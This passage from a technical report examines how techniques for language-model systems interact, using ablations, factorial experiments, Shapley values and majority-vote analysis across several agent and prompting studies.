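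| + GOLD, which focuses training on solutions the model already finds likely | 12.4% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| + clustering, which groups programs that behave alike | 12.2% | 24.1% | 28.4% |

Clustering seems useless with 1,000 programs but is the most valuable step with a million. This is because the system first filters out programs that fail the example tests, and on average only about 0.6% of this model's programs pass. Out of 1,000 programs, about six remain, and the system may submit ten, so it can usually submit them all. Out of a million, about 6,000 remain, and choosing from different clusters helps the system avoid submitting ten programs that make the same mistake.

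Fine-tuning on correct solutions helps less as the system writes more programs. It added 3.8 points with 1,000 programs and only 0.8 with a million. A better-trained model finds a correct program sooner, which matters less when the system writes a million programs. The gains from fine-tuning and heavy sampling therefore partly overlap, whereas clustering helps more when the system samples heavily.

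Some steps in the sequence are hard to interpret because the study tested only one order. With 1,000 programs, adding the labels for type and difficulty lowered the score from 7.7% to 6.8%, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. The next step, training on correct solutions, brought the largest gain in the column. That training may work better with the labels, or it might have raised the score even more without them. METR's agent experiment also tested only one order, with OpenAI's training before METR's own additions.

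Zhou and colleagues also built their scaffold in steps, using two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model that handles images. They started with raw access to the tools, then added what they call a capability layer. This layer gives the model full descriptions of the tools and converts their output into a form the model can read, such as an outline drawn on the picture instead of a list of coordinates. Next they added a memory for text and data, and finally one that also keeps images for later use. The scores are averages of three runs.

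| Step | All tasks, 8B model | All tasks, 32B model | General image questions, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 37.1% | 41.3% | 58.0% |
| + raw tools | 40.8% | 45.6% | 52.4% |
| + capability layer | 44.2% | 48.8% | 56.1% |
| + memory for text and data | 44.9% | 49.1% | 57.5% |
| + memory for images | 47.1% | 52.5% | 59.8% |

Across all tasks, the steps added 3.8, 3.4, 0.7 and 2.2 points to the 8B model, for a total of about 10. (The paper's text gives 3.1 for the last step, which does not match its scores.) The gains did not show the steady decline that a general rule of diminishing returns would predict.

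The last column shows that tools can look harmful if testing stops after the first step. On general image questions, which include tests for invented details, adding raw tools lowered the 8B model's score by 5.6 points. The later layers raised it to 1.8 points above the score without tools. The tools were probably hard for a small model to use until the other layers made the tools' results readable and kept them available.

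This order is natural, since a layer that presents the output of tools does nothing without tools. But the text memory's small contribution is less certain. It might have added more than 0.7 points, or nothing, if the image memory had been added first.

### Removing parts from a finished system

Removal studies measure what each part contributes when everything else is present. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold from Huawei's openJiuwen project that operates desktop programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. With Claude Opus 5, it completed 93.5% of the 361 tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of such work, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent using the same model.

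Yu and colleagues switched off each of the scaffold's three main parts in turn. Before the first action, the first part inspects the computer, determines whether the task is possible and gives the model rules about the programs involved. The second manages what the model remembers, keeping the last three screenshots and warning about unsaved work. After each action, the third reports whether the action went through and shows the new state of the window.

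| Part removed | Tasks tested | Full score | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection before acting | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| Memory management, keeping one screenshot | 93 | 83.2 | 77.1 |
| Memory management, keeping all screenshots | 93 | 83.2 | 78.1 |
| Checks after each action | 49 | 49 | 47 |

These losses are weak evidence about which part matters most. Yu and colleagues tested each part on its own set of tasks, chosen because they expected that part to be useful there, so the rows are not comparable. Removing the memory management also switched off five kinds of reminder and warning and changed the number of screenshots, so the loss of 5 or 6 points can't be traced to any one of these changes.

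Each setting was run only once. The full agent scored perfectly on two of the three task sets, so a second run could only match that score or fall below it, even with nothing removed. Without the checks, the agent failed two tasks that it had passed in the full run, but the full agent had also failed one of them in an earlier run. Scores fell by similar amounts in the two memory tests, but both were compared with the same full run, so a lucky full run would have inflated both drops.

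The logs are more informative than the scores. On tasks in GIMP, an image editor, removing the automatic checks increased the agent's requests to see the screen from 61 to 195 and its model calls from 331 to 513. The estimated cost rose by 57%. Neither of the two lost tasks failed because of a missing check. In effect, the model did the checking itself when it no longer got pictures of the result.

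A small drop after removal can therefore mean that another part is doing the removed part's job. The inspection before acting is a second example. It is partly meant to recognise impossible tasks, but the agent without it still identified all 14 impossible tasks among the 50. The only tasks it lost were three possible ones, two of them because it had not received a rule about how such tasks are normally done. For example, when a task mentioned "the current directory," it used the home folder instead of the folder open in the terminal. The score alone does not show that the rules mattered more here than the test for impossible tasks.

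When two parts can replace each other, removing one at a time understates how much each contributes. Suppose a scaffold has two checks that catch the same ten errors. Removing either check leaves the score unchanged, but removing both leads to ten more wrong answers. A developer who saw only the single removals might wrongly conclude that neither check was needed. Removing parts in pairs would reveal the overlap. With five parts, this adds ten runs for a total of 16, half the 32 needed to test every combination.

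### When testing one technique at a time is enough

For many practical decisions, it is enough to test the addition or removal of one technique. A developer deciding whether to keep paying for a verifier needs the present system's score with and without it. The verifier's effect on a plain model doesn't matter, because the developer doesn't plan to run one. Someone who wants only the total gain from a set of techniques can compare the plain model with the full system and ignore the steps between.

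One-at-a-time tests also work well for choosing between alternatives. Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of adapting their scaffold to a new kind of task, rewriting its instructions or building new tools. They first examined failed attempts to see which change each dataset seemed to need. On two datasets where unclear instructions appeared to be the main problem, rewriting them raised scores by 4.1 and 3.7 points, while new tools added 0.2 and 0.1. On two others, new tools raised scores by 8.2 and 4.5 points, while rewriting lowered them slightly. They did not test both changes together, but the differences are large enough for a developer on a small budget to decide which to try first.

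A team can also use the runs it saves to repeat tests. With a budget of 32 runs, it could test every combination of five techniques once, or six versions five times each. Repetition may be the better choice for agents, whose results vary between attempts, when the team has only one or two decisions to make. Another compromise is to add each technique alone to the plain model and also remove each one from the full system, which takes 12 runs for five techniques. A large difference between the gain from adding a technique and the loss from removing it suggests that it interacts with other techniques. A small difference is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a technique can overlap with one technique and complement another, and the two effects may cancel.

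Removing one technique at a time doesn't reliably show what will happen when several are removed at once. Each result measures how much performance drops when only that technique is missing, and all the other drops may change once it is gone. A developer who wants to cut costs should remove the least useful technique, measure the others again, and then decide which to remove next.

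## Experiments that test every combination

A factorial experiment tests every on/off combination of a set of techniques. It takes more runs than adding or removing one technique at a time, but it shows what each technique adds to every combination of the others.

### Main effects, interactions and Shapley values

In the invented example with a joint score of 72%, technique A adds 20 points without B and 17 with it, while B adds 15 without A and 12 with it. A technique's main effect is the average of its two gains, which is 18.5 points for A and 13.5 for B. The interaction is the 3-point drop in each technique's gain when the other is also used.

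The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Applied to techniques, it is the average amount a technique adds across all the orders in which a developer could add the techniques. Two techniques have only two orders, so A's Shapley value is again the average of 20 and 17, which is 18.5. B's is 13.5, and the two values add up to the full gain of 32 points. *Compositional RL* (2026), which applies the method to teams of models, lists this as one of four properties that no other method of dividing credit has in combination. The other three are that interchangeable members get equal credit, a member that never changes the result gets none, and each member's credits from two games add up when the games are combined.

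With three or more techniques, main effects and Shapley values can differ. The main effect gives equal weight to every combination of the other techniques. The Shapley value weights each combination by how often it occurs when techniques arrive in random order. If there are n techniques and s of them are already on, the weight is

s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!

With three techniques, the gain from adding one gets a weight of one third if it is added first, one third if it is added last, and one sixth for each of the two cases where it is added to just one other technique.

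Neither number shows whether techniques overlap. A technique that adds 37 points alone and nothing alongside B would also have an average gain of 18.5 points. A developer who already uses B needs to see the gains with and without B separately.

### Translating theorems for a proof checker

Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, tested an agent with all eight combinations of three tools. The agent's task was to translate the statements of 400 theorems, but not their proofs, from English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The agent ran on GPT-5.2, and the theorems came from university notes and textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra.

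Compiler feedback lets the agent run its Lean code and read the error messages. Search lets it look up names and definitions in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and search the web. The expert drafter is Herald, a small model fine-tuned for this kind of translation. A translation counts as faithful if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in separate calls, judge that it has the right meaning.

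| Tools | Compiles | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.25% | 19.75% |
| Drafter | 30.25% | 24.50% |
| Search | 45.50% | 33.00% |
| Drafter and search | 50.00% | 36.00% |
| Feedback | 91.50% | 61.25% |
| Feedback and drafter | 93.50% | 58.75% |
| Feedback and search | 87.25% | 62.00% |
| All three | 89.50% | 60.50% |

Feedback has a main effect of 32.3 points, search 6.8 and the drafter 0.9. But search adds 12.4 points without feedback and only 1.2 with it, averaged over versions with and without the drafter. The drafter adds 3.9 points without feedback and subtracts 2.0 with it.

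The 95% intervals extend 3 to 4 points in each direction for the main effects and should be about twice as wide for the interactions. The −11.1-point interaction between search and feedback is therefore well outside the range of chance. The −5.9-point interaction between the drafter and feedback is borderline, and the 2-point loss could easily be chance. So the drafter probably becomes redundant once the agent has feedback, but the experiment doesn't show that the drafter is harmful.

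The table compares the earlier rules' predictions with real scores for search plus feedback, once without the drafter and once with it.

| Rule | Prediction without drafter | Prediction with drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Add points | 74.5% | 70.3% |
| Remove shares of errors | 67.6% | 65.0% |
| Add log-odds | 76.0% | 71.2% |
| Actual score | 62.0% | 60.5% |

All three rules predict too much. The error-share rule comes closest. Without the drafter, its prediction is 5.6 points too high, a gap small enough that chance might explain part of it.

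For the version with no tools in the first column, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2's single direct answer instead of an agent, so the gain from search alone may include some benefit from working in several steps. The second column is a useful check because all four versions are agents. The pair still falls short there.

Search and compiler feedback may overlap because both get most of their information from the same copy of Lean and Mathlib. For example, the agent can find out that a name doesn't exist by searching before it writes the code or by compiling afterwards. The tool logs fit this explanation. Adding search to feedback cut the number of compiler runs from 1,496 to 1,050, while the agent made 1,726 searches. The agent was getting some of the same information through search instead, with more tool calls in total but about the same accuracy.

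A tool can also become redundant because the agent seldom calls it when other tools are available, which limits how much it can add. According to the drafter's logs, the agent requested 257 drafts when it had feedback and the drafter, but 112 when it also had search.

### Overlap or a ceiling?

Search may add little to feedback because the models can prove few of the remaining theorems. Zhang and colleagues also gave all three tools to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three models scored between about 20% and 29% without tools, but with them GPT-5.2 reached 60.5% and the other two reached 65.5%. These similar scores suggest a common limit.

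A ceiling of 65.5% would explain most of the shortfall. With that ceiling, the log-odds rule predicts 63.6% for search plus feedback, close to the actual 62.0%. But with a ceiling of 80%, it predicts 70.0%, so this explanation depends on the true ceiling, which nobody has measured.

The compilation rates help explain the limit. Without tools, 74% of the translations failed to compile, and about 7% compiled but had the wrong meaning. With feedback alone, those figures were 8.5% and 30%. Search and compiler feedback both mainly help the agent write valid Lean. Neither reliably detects valid statements whose meaning differs from that of the original theorem. Once feedback has fixed most of the invalid code, search has few errors left that it can fix, which would explain both the overlap and the plateau.

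The theorems themselves don't seem to cause the plateau near 65%. In a pilot on 12 of them, a system called Aristotle translated 11 faithfully and the agent translated 8, but that is a tiny sample.

Part of the limit may come from the marking. A Lean expert reviewed 138 translations that the judges had accepted and agreed with the judges on all but three. The expert did not review rejected translations, so the judges may have rejected some correct ones. If we count only Gemini's verdicts, feedback scores 76.0%, and feedback with search scores 72.8%. The lowest of the three predictions for the pair is then 81%. Even with a ceiling at 78.8%, the highest score any agent got from Gemini, the log-odds rule predicts about 78%. The ceiling therefore explains less of the shortfall under Gemini's more lenient marking, so real overlap between feedback and search is more likely.

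### Five parts of an agent

Liu's experiment combines five scaffold components rather than three tools. Four are blocks of instructions: make a plan, keep a record of facts, reason under set headings, and reflect on each step. The fifth gives the model its tools. Liu tested all 32 combinations with Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA and GSM8K, and with the 70B version on HotpotQA only. The agent could take four steps per question.

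The table shows some of the combinations. HotpotQA scores are F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the official one. GSM8K scores are the share of correct answers.

| Components | HotpotQA, 8B, first run | HotpotQA, 8B, mean of ten runs | HotpotQA, 70B | GSM8K, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.369 | 0.22 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.441 | 0.33 |
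| Tools, memory, reflection | 0.204 | 0.193 | 0.431 | 0.38 |
| Tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.441 | 0.43 |
| Tools, planning, reasoning, reflection | 0.254 | 0.170 | 0.434 | Not listed |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 | 0.372 | 0.24 |

On HotpotQA, the small model did best with tools alone. On GSM8K, it did best with tools, reasoning and reflection, and scored 19 points lower with all five components. Planning had a negative Shapley value on both benchmarks, meaning that adding it lowered the score on average.

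The ten-run check supports the claim that components can interfere with each other. Tools alone beat the full set in eight of ten runs (p = 0.023, meaning that results at least this far apart would occur about 2% of the time if the two were equally good). Adding only reflection to tools lowered the mean from 0.233 to 0.193 (p = 0.008). All ten sets in the check that add something to tools scored lower than tools alone, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them.

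The ten runs also show that results from a single run are unreliable. The combination of tools, planning, reasoning and reflection ranked third of 32 in the first run but had the lowest ten-run mean of the sets Liu lists. In the first run, reasoning and reflection each appeared to lower the score when added to tools, but adding both appeared to do almost no harm. Adding up their separate losses predicted a score of 0.145 for tools, reasoning and reflection in that run, and the actual score was 0.271. With the ten-run means, the prediction is 0.175 and the actual mean is 0.220, so the apparent benefit of combining reasoning and reflection shrank by almost two thirds.

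The 70B results suggest a reversal, but they are not strong evidence because each score comes from one run of 100 questions. Adding reflection to tools raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, a difference of about 0.07, while scores in the 8B experiment typically varied by about 0.04 between runs. Tools alone also ranked second to last among the 16 sets that included tools. A larger model may well be better at following several sets of instructions at once.

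The components barely changed the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model. Liu tested eight combinations, and all scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Liu also reports that memory lowered one of Haiku's scores by 5%, which can't be right if all eight scores lie within that range.

### Problems with the agent experiment

The effect of tools is inflated because the tool instructions also contain the command for submitting an answer. Without tools, the model isn't given this command, so it may lose points on questions it can answer. Liu acknowledges this problem, which appears to be severe on GSM8K. The Shapley values there add up to 0.24, the same as the score with all five components, so the model must have scored zero with none. *To CoT or not to CoT?* reports that the same model scored 18.5% with direct answers and 85.4% with step-by-step reasoning.

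Even with the best set of components, the model answered only 43% of questions correctly, about half as many as when it was simply asked to reason in steps. The answer format and the limits of four steps and 256 tokens per step may have lowered its score. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how components combine in this scaffold than of how to get good answers from Llama.

The submission command also makes the effects look more additive than they are. Tools alone explain 86% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores, while the full additive model explains 92%. Among the 16 combinations that include tools, an additive model of planning, memory, reasoning and reflection explains 37% of the variation. In a sample this small, four predictors would explain about 27% even if the scores were random. The data therefore give little support to the conclusion that developers can assess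 each component separately.

Liu also reports that some smaller set matched or beat the full set in all six settings tested. That would usually happen even if the components made no difference, because the full set would come first by chance only about once in 32 tries, given 32 combinations. The ten-run comparison is better evidence because it repeats specific combinations, although Liu chose the tools-only combination after it won the first run. Excluding that run raises the p-value from 0.023 to 0.046.

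A developer could add the most useful component, test again, and stop when nothing helps. On GSM8K, this method would have found the best score in the experiment. Adding reflection to tools raises the score from 0.22 to 0.33, and then adding reasoning raises it to 0.43. These results contradict Liu's claim that the method would stop at tools alone because every single addition lowers the score. On HotpotQA, the method would also have found the top score for both model sizes. It could still fail where two components help only as a pair, but these results don't show that.

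To check whether longer prompts caused the losses, Liu replaced components with meaningless text of the same length. The padded prompts scored about 0.03, roughly the same as other prompts without tools. They probably lacked the submission command too, so they can't show how prompt length affects a working agent. Adding the padding to the tool instructions would have been a better test.

The results also varied with the wording of the instructions. Tools alone beat the full set under all three phrasings, but by 3%, 20% and 13%, and the ranking of the combinations changed considerably between phrasings. In a small test of component order, the best order for planning and tools scored 62% higher than the worst. Some apparent interactions between two techniques may therefore come from how one developer worded and arranged them.

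### Thousands of prompts for one sum

In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) avoided the noise in Liu's experiment by choosing a much simpler task. They asked two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, to complete "3+2=". Each prompt could include one of seven instructions or none before the question, along with any selection from a set of ten solved sums, five of which had wrong answers. This makes 8 × 2^10, or 8,192, different prompts.

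The researchers measured how much each prompt raised or lowered the probability that the model's next token was "5". They read this probability directly from the model instead of sampling repeated answers. A regression that gives each part of the prompt a fixed effect explained 72% of the variation for Mistral and 76% for GPT-OSS. Adding terms for combinations of examples raised these figures to as much as 86% and 80%, after a penalty for the number of terms.

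These interactions are more convincing than those in the agent experiment because they are estimated from thousands of prompts. Most of the interactions involve wrong examples. One wrong sum does a lot of damage, and a second often adds less than it would do alone. For example, "1+0=2" and "2+2=3" had a positive interaction for Mistral, as did "1+3=2" and "4+3=5" for GPT-OSS.

Part of this softening is automatic, because a probability can't fall below zero. On Mistral, adding up the separate effects of all five wrong sums predicts a slightly negative score for a prompt with only those sums, so there must be some positive interaction. This floor at zero is the counterpart of a ceiling on a benchmark, and it can produce a positive interaction even if the model treats a second wrong example the same way as the first.

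Correct examples and sensible instructions did not reliably help. The instruction "Pretend you're a math expert" had almost no effect on Mistral but hurt GPT-OSS more than any other part of the prompt. The results come from a single sum that both models could be expected to answer correctly, so they show more about how these models respond to a prompt than about how techniques help with hard problems.

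Lauziere and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which closely matched the regression's separate effects, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.997. They treat this as a check on their method, but it is a weak one because both calculations average the same differences between prompts with slightly different weights, so they should agree even when interactions are large.

### Choosing modules by their Shapley values

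Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, used Shapley values to find out which parts of an agent most need a strong model. Their agent has separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, all initially run by Llama 3 8B. The experiment replaces Llama with a stronger model in each of the 16 possible combinations of modules. Because no module is ever switched off, a low value for reflection means that using a stronger model there adds little, not that reflection is useless.

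The most valuable module varied with the task. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Llama, the score on math problems rose by 65 points, and the action module accounted for 44 of them. On operating-system tasks, the score rose by 60 points, and reasoning accounted for 46. Reflection seldom contributed more than a few points.

Here again, upgrading a module can lower the score in one combination even when its average effect is positive. On algebra problems, Llama scored 21.6% when it ran every module. Giving only the planning to Claude lowered the score to 18.4%, although planning had a positive Shapley value on math overall. A better plan may not help an agent that can't carry it out. The score was 63.2% when Claude handled both planning and action, and 78.0% when it also handled reasoning.

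Yang and colleagues recommend picking the model with the highest Shapley value for each module. On the shopping tasks, this mixed agent scored 43.3%, compared with 37.5% for the best single-model agent. But on math it scored 83.8%, less than the 86.6% for Qwen2.5 32B in all four modules. The Shapley values come from combinations of each model with Llama, so they don't measure how well Claude's plans suit Qwen's actions.

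The values also depend on the starting model. When GPT-3.5 replaced Llama in that role, 92% of the pairwise rankings of models on reasoning stayed the same, but only 58% of those on reflection did, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Retrieval pipelines

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) studied systems that find documents and use them to answer questions. They varied eight stages, such as how the system cuts documents into passages, searches them and checks the answer. With two to five options per stage, there were 30,720 combinations, and testing them all would have cost an estimated $600,000 in model calls. They used a statistical method to choose a small subset that would still be informative, and ran 167 combinations with GPT-5.1 writing the answers.

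Three changes improved document retrieval the most when tested separately: having a second model rerank the results, switching off a filter that favours variety, and adding information about the source document to each passage. Their combined gains predicted a 47% improvement over the standard system, but using all three improved it by 17%. Across 17 combinations, the shortfall ranged from 7% to 72% of the predicted gain, with a median of 41%. Levy and colleagues suggest that reranking already removes many of the poor results that the variety filter let in, so switching off the filter helps less.

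The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. The pipeline that combined the three changes differed from the standard system in other ways, such as how it divided documents, and those differences could have helped or hurt. Choosing the three largest gains after seeing the results also tends to favor gains inflated by chance, and the retrieval test had only 93 questions.

Gains in faithfulness, which here means that the documents support the answer, looked additive. The separate gains added up to a predicted improvement of 28%, and the best complete pipeline achieved 32%. This is a looser comparison, because choosing the best of many pipelines favours a high score. Before the experiment, Levy and colleagues had decided to count interactions in faithfulness as large only if they explained at least 20% of the variation between pipelines, and the interactions explained less than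 that.

A follow-up tested all 20 combinations of five ways to rewrite the question and four ways to check the evidence. The interaction was statistically detectable but small. A checking method that drafts several answers and verifies them did 4.7 points better than the separate effects predicted when the question was split into parts, and 4.1 points worse when it was expanded with related terms. Splitting gives the checker distinct problems to work on, while expansion may bring in competing evidence. Even two stages with different jobs can therefore work well or badly together, depending on how each is done.

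The best pipeline also changed with the size of the collection. A simpler design retrieved documents best from collections of 5,000 and 15,000. A more elaborate one did better from 25,000 documents upwards, and led by 13.7% at 200,000. The extra parts had little to improve on a small collection, so a developer who tested only on one would have left them out.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

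The largest overlap appears in *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in simulated workspaces. It compares agents with neither, one or both of two additions to the scaffold: a set of skills and a meta prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold, each addition alone raised the success rate by 58 points from nearly zero. The interaction was −60 points, so both together did no better than either alone. In Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, the separate gains were 46 and 49 points and the interaction was −44. With the weaker Gemini Flash-Lite, the two gains were roughly additive.

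*ClawsBench* attributes the overlap to a ceiling on task difficulty. As with the Lean theorems, the success rates alone can't rule out another explanation, that both additions supply the same missing information. If the two additions were independent and every task were solvable, the error-share rule would predict a success rate of about 82% for the pair in OpenClaw. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know which tasks each version completed and whether another technique could solve the rest.

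The meta prompt could still be worth keeping alongside the skills, even though their effects on success rate overlap almost completely. Skills led agents to take more unsafe actions, and the meta prompt significantly reduced that increase in two of the combinations of scaffold and model.

The more steps a task has, the more chances there are for a small fault to ruin the result. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, prepare input files for a simulator of underground rock and fluids. The unaided agent made about 90 tool calls per task on the harder set. They tested four additions: a search tool for the documentation, a sheet of useful terms, a validity check the agent could call, and the same check run automatically whenever the agent tried to finish.

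On ten harder tasks, the agent's files scored 0.720 for similarity to the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two checks together raised this to 0.781, and adding the sheet of terms brought it only to 0.783. The sheet with just the optional check scored 0.768. Most of the gain came from preventing rare failures in which the agent submitted an empty or unreadable file and scored zero, and a second addition can't improve the score by preventing a failure that the first already prevents.

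This experiment used a fractional design, testing eight of the 16 combinations. The design can estimate each addition's main effect separately from the interactions between pairs, but it mixes those interactions with one another. For example, it can't distinguish an interaction between the search tool and the automatic check from one between the optional check and the sheet of terms. Each of the eight versions has zero, two or four additions, so the experiment never tests one alone and can't show whether either check would have been enough by itself.

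On the 17 easier tasks, the unaided agent scored 0.910, and no combination scored above 0.921. The documentation search lowered scores by 0.037 on average, the largest of the four effects. This suggests that extra information can lower an agent's scores when it already does well.

Other studies cover a wider range of agents but don't isolate the techniques. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) fits a regression to the performance of agents with different structures on six benchmarks. It finds that coordination between agents tends to have greater drawbacks in work that relies heavily on tools. The regression explains 37% of the variation in performance, so factors it doesn't include could account for much of the rest.

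Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, come closer to a factorial experiment on long tasks. They gave four open models real software problems and work in a command-line terminal, and tested every combination of five ways of managing a long history and four limits on its length. The two factors clearly interacted. Managing the history helped most when the limit was tight, mainly because it kept the agent from running out of room before it could finish. One method let the agent recover text that the scaffold had removed, but the models rarely used this option and it did not improve accuracy.

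The value of planning and tools also depended on the model. An explicit plan helped weaker models get far enough to attempt a fix, while for stronger ones it mostly saved money. Ready-made tools for reading and editing files helped models that were poor at using the command line, but stronger models could manage without them. The drafter and Liu's components also helped capable models less. However, feedback helped all three models in the Lean experiment, which shows that a strong model can still depend heavily on one tool.

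Fan and colleagues tested 176 settings but never removed the plan and the ready-made tools together. They also tested each removal with only one way of managing the history. An agent might cope without a plan because its tools or a summary of its history keep it on track. Testing every combination of the three choices, with history management on or off at a single length limit, would have taken four more versions for each model and benchmark, or 32 settings in all.

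## Sampling many answers, and comparisons at equal cost

Many scaffolds also call the model more often than a plain prompt does, and extra attempts alone can raise a score. To find out what a debugging step or a debate adds, we need to compare it with spending the same money on more answers. The simplest way to combine those answers is to take a majority vote.

### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. If the model answers three times independently, the majority answer is right when all three answers are right (0.6³, or 21.6%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%), for a total of 64.8%. With 11 answers, the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101 answers, about 98%.

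If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 35.2% with three answers and about 2% with 101. Voting favours the model's most common answer, even if it is wrong. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the model would score 50% with or without the vote.

A benchmark score therefore doesn't show how much voting will help. One model that scores 60% might have a 60% chance of getting each question right, and voting could bring it close to 100%. Another might always get the same 60% of questions right, and voting would change nothing. Voting removes random errors, but not errors that the samples share, such as a misread question or a missing fact.

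When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half of the votes. An answer that the model gives 30% of the time will eventually win if no other answer exceeds 20%. The expected lead in votes grows in proportion to the number of samples, while chance variation grows only with its square root, so halving the percentage gap between the top two answers requires about four times as many samples for the same reliability.

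### Why good prompts can lose their lead

In the examples above, how much voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed, which the prompt can change. In *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight prompting methods on six models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini, using six benchmarks that covered math and high-school science. For five of the methods, including direct questions and plain chain of thought, they sampled many answers to each question and took a vote. The other three methods already use several rounds or lines of reasoning, so the researchers increased the number of those instead. They compared the methods both at equal numbers of samples and at equal token cost.

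Some elaborate prompts scored highest with few samples, but with many samples, plain chain of thought had the highest average score on all six models. About 80% of the results for individual models and benchmarks followed this pattern. In some of the others, asking the question directly scored highest.

To explain this, Liu and colleagues call a question easy for a given prompt if the right answer is the most common one, and hard if a wrong answer is more common. Sampling more answers and choosing the most common one pushes the success rate towards 100% on easy questions and towards zero on hard ones. In their example, a prompt that breaks the problem into smaller questions gets the right answer 40% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Chain of thought is right only 30% of the time, but no single wrong answer comes up more than 20% of the time. Chain of thought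 therefore does worse with one sample but overtakes the other prompt when many are taken.

The ranking can also change on a question that is easy for both prompts. The next table shows a GSM8K question on which step-back prompting, where the model first states the relevant principles, starts ahead. The 25-sample figures are approximations calculated for this report.

| | Step-back prompting | Chain of thought |
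|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers | 64% | 60% |
| Shares of the two wrong answers | 35% and 1% | 20% and 20% |
| Vote right with 1 sample | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| Vote right with 3 samples | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| Vote right with 5 samples | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Vote right with 25 samples | about 94% | about 99% |

Prompting and voting interact. Step-back prompting concentrates its errors on one common wrong answer, while chain of thought splits them between two less common ones. Step-back prompting adds 4 points when the system gives a single answer but lowers the score by 1.2 points when it votes over five. A developer who added the prompt's gain on single answers to the gain from voting would overestimate the combined gain.

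Liu and colleagues can predict when one prompt will overtake another. They use 40 samples per question to estimate p, the share of right answers, and q, the share of the most common wrong answer. The chance that a vote over N samples is right is then roughly

Φ( (p − q) × √N / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Averaging over the questions gives the predicted score. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the predictions were off by less than 1% with ten or more samples, and they picked the best prompt at all 11 sample counts tested. The winner was the problem-splitting prompt with one sample, chain of thought with three to ten, and step-back prompting from 20 upwards. So even this demonstration is an exception to the general rule that chain of thought wins in the end.

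The formula treats the counts of right and wrong answers as independent, although a vote for one can't go to the other. In the two-answer example with 11 votes, it gives 83% instead of the correct 75%. Adding 2pq under the square root in the denominator fixes this. The error matters less on a benchmark where most questions have a clear favourite. A developer also needs to know the right answers to estimate p, so the method can help choose a prompt on a test set but can't help a user decide which answer to trust.

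With unlimited samples, the prompts would reach similar scores. Chain of thought leads the next-best prompt by 0.1 to 1.0 points, depending on the model. The study therefore gives a good reason not to use an elaborate prompt when voting over sampled answers, but it doesn't show that chain of thought is much better.

Users can't get the study's largest gains in practice, because they depend on knowing the right answers in advance. With ten samples, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 97.4% on GSM8K and from 15.2% to 61.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The system used the right answers to pick the best prompt for each question and to stop after one sample if the question was hard for that prompt.

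Most of the gain disappeared when the models had to make these decisions themselves. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B labelled too many questions as easy and scored about the same as with ordinary voting. When asked to pick a prompt, it chose chain of thought for 99.7% of the questions. Its difficulty labels did help on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but much less than perfect information did.

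### Voting with stronger models

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested whether sampling many answers is still worthwhile with newer models. Loo compared single chain-of-thought answers with 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 samples from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and with up to 15 from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On HotpotQA, taking 20 samples raised Flash-Lite's score by only 0.4 points, or one more correct answer out of 250, and used about 20 times as many tokens. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.2% with three samples and to 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens.

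Loo concludes that sampling has become wasteful on problems that models already solve reliably. That is a fair conclusion about cost, but the gain on MATH-500 looks small partly because there were few errors left to remove. Going from 98% to 99.6% removes four fifths of the errors, and in log-odds it is twice the gain PaLM 540B got from voting on GSM8K. The Gemini figure depends on only a handful of questions, so it shows neither that voting has become more powerful nor that it has stopped working.

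Flash-Lite's MATH-500 score rose until about ten samples and fell slightly beyond 15. Loo suggests that extra samples spoil answers the model would otherwise get right. With a plain vote, extra samples can't lower the expected success rate on easy questions, but Loo instead had another model read all the answers and choose the most consistent one. That model may have done worse with more to read. Hard questions or chance could also explain the drop.

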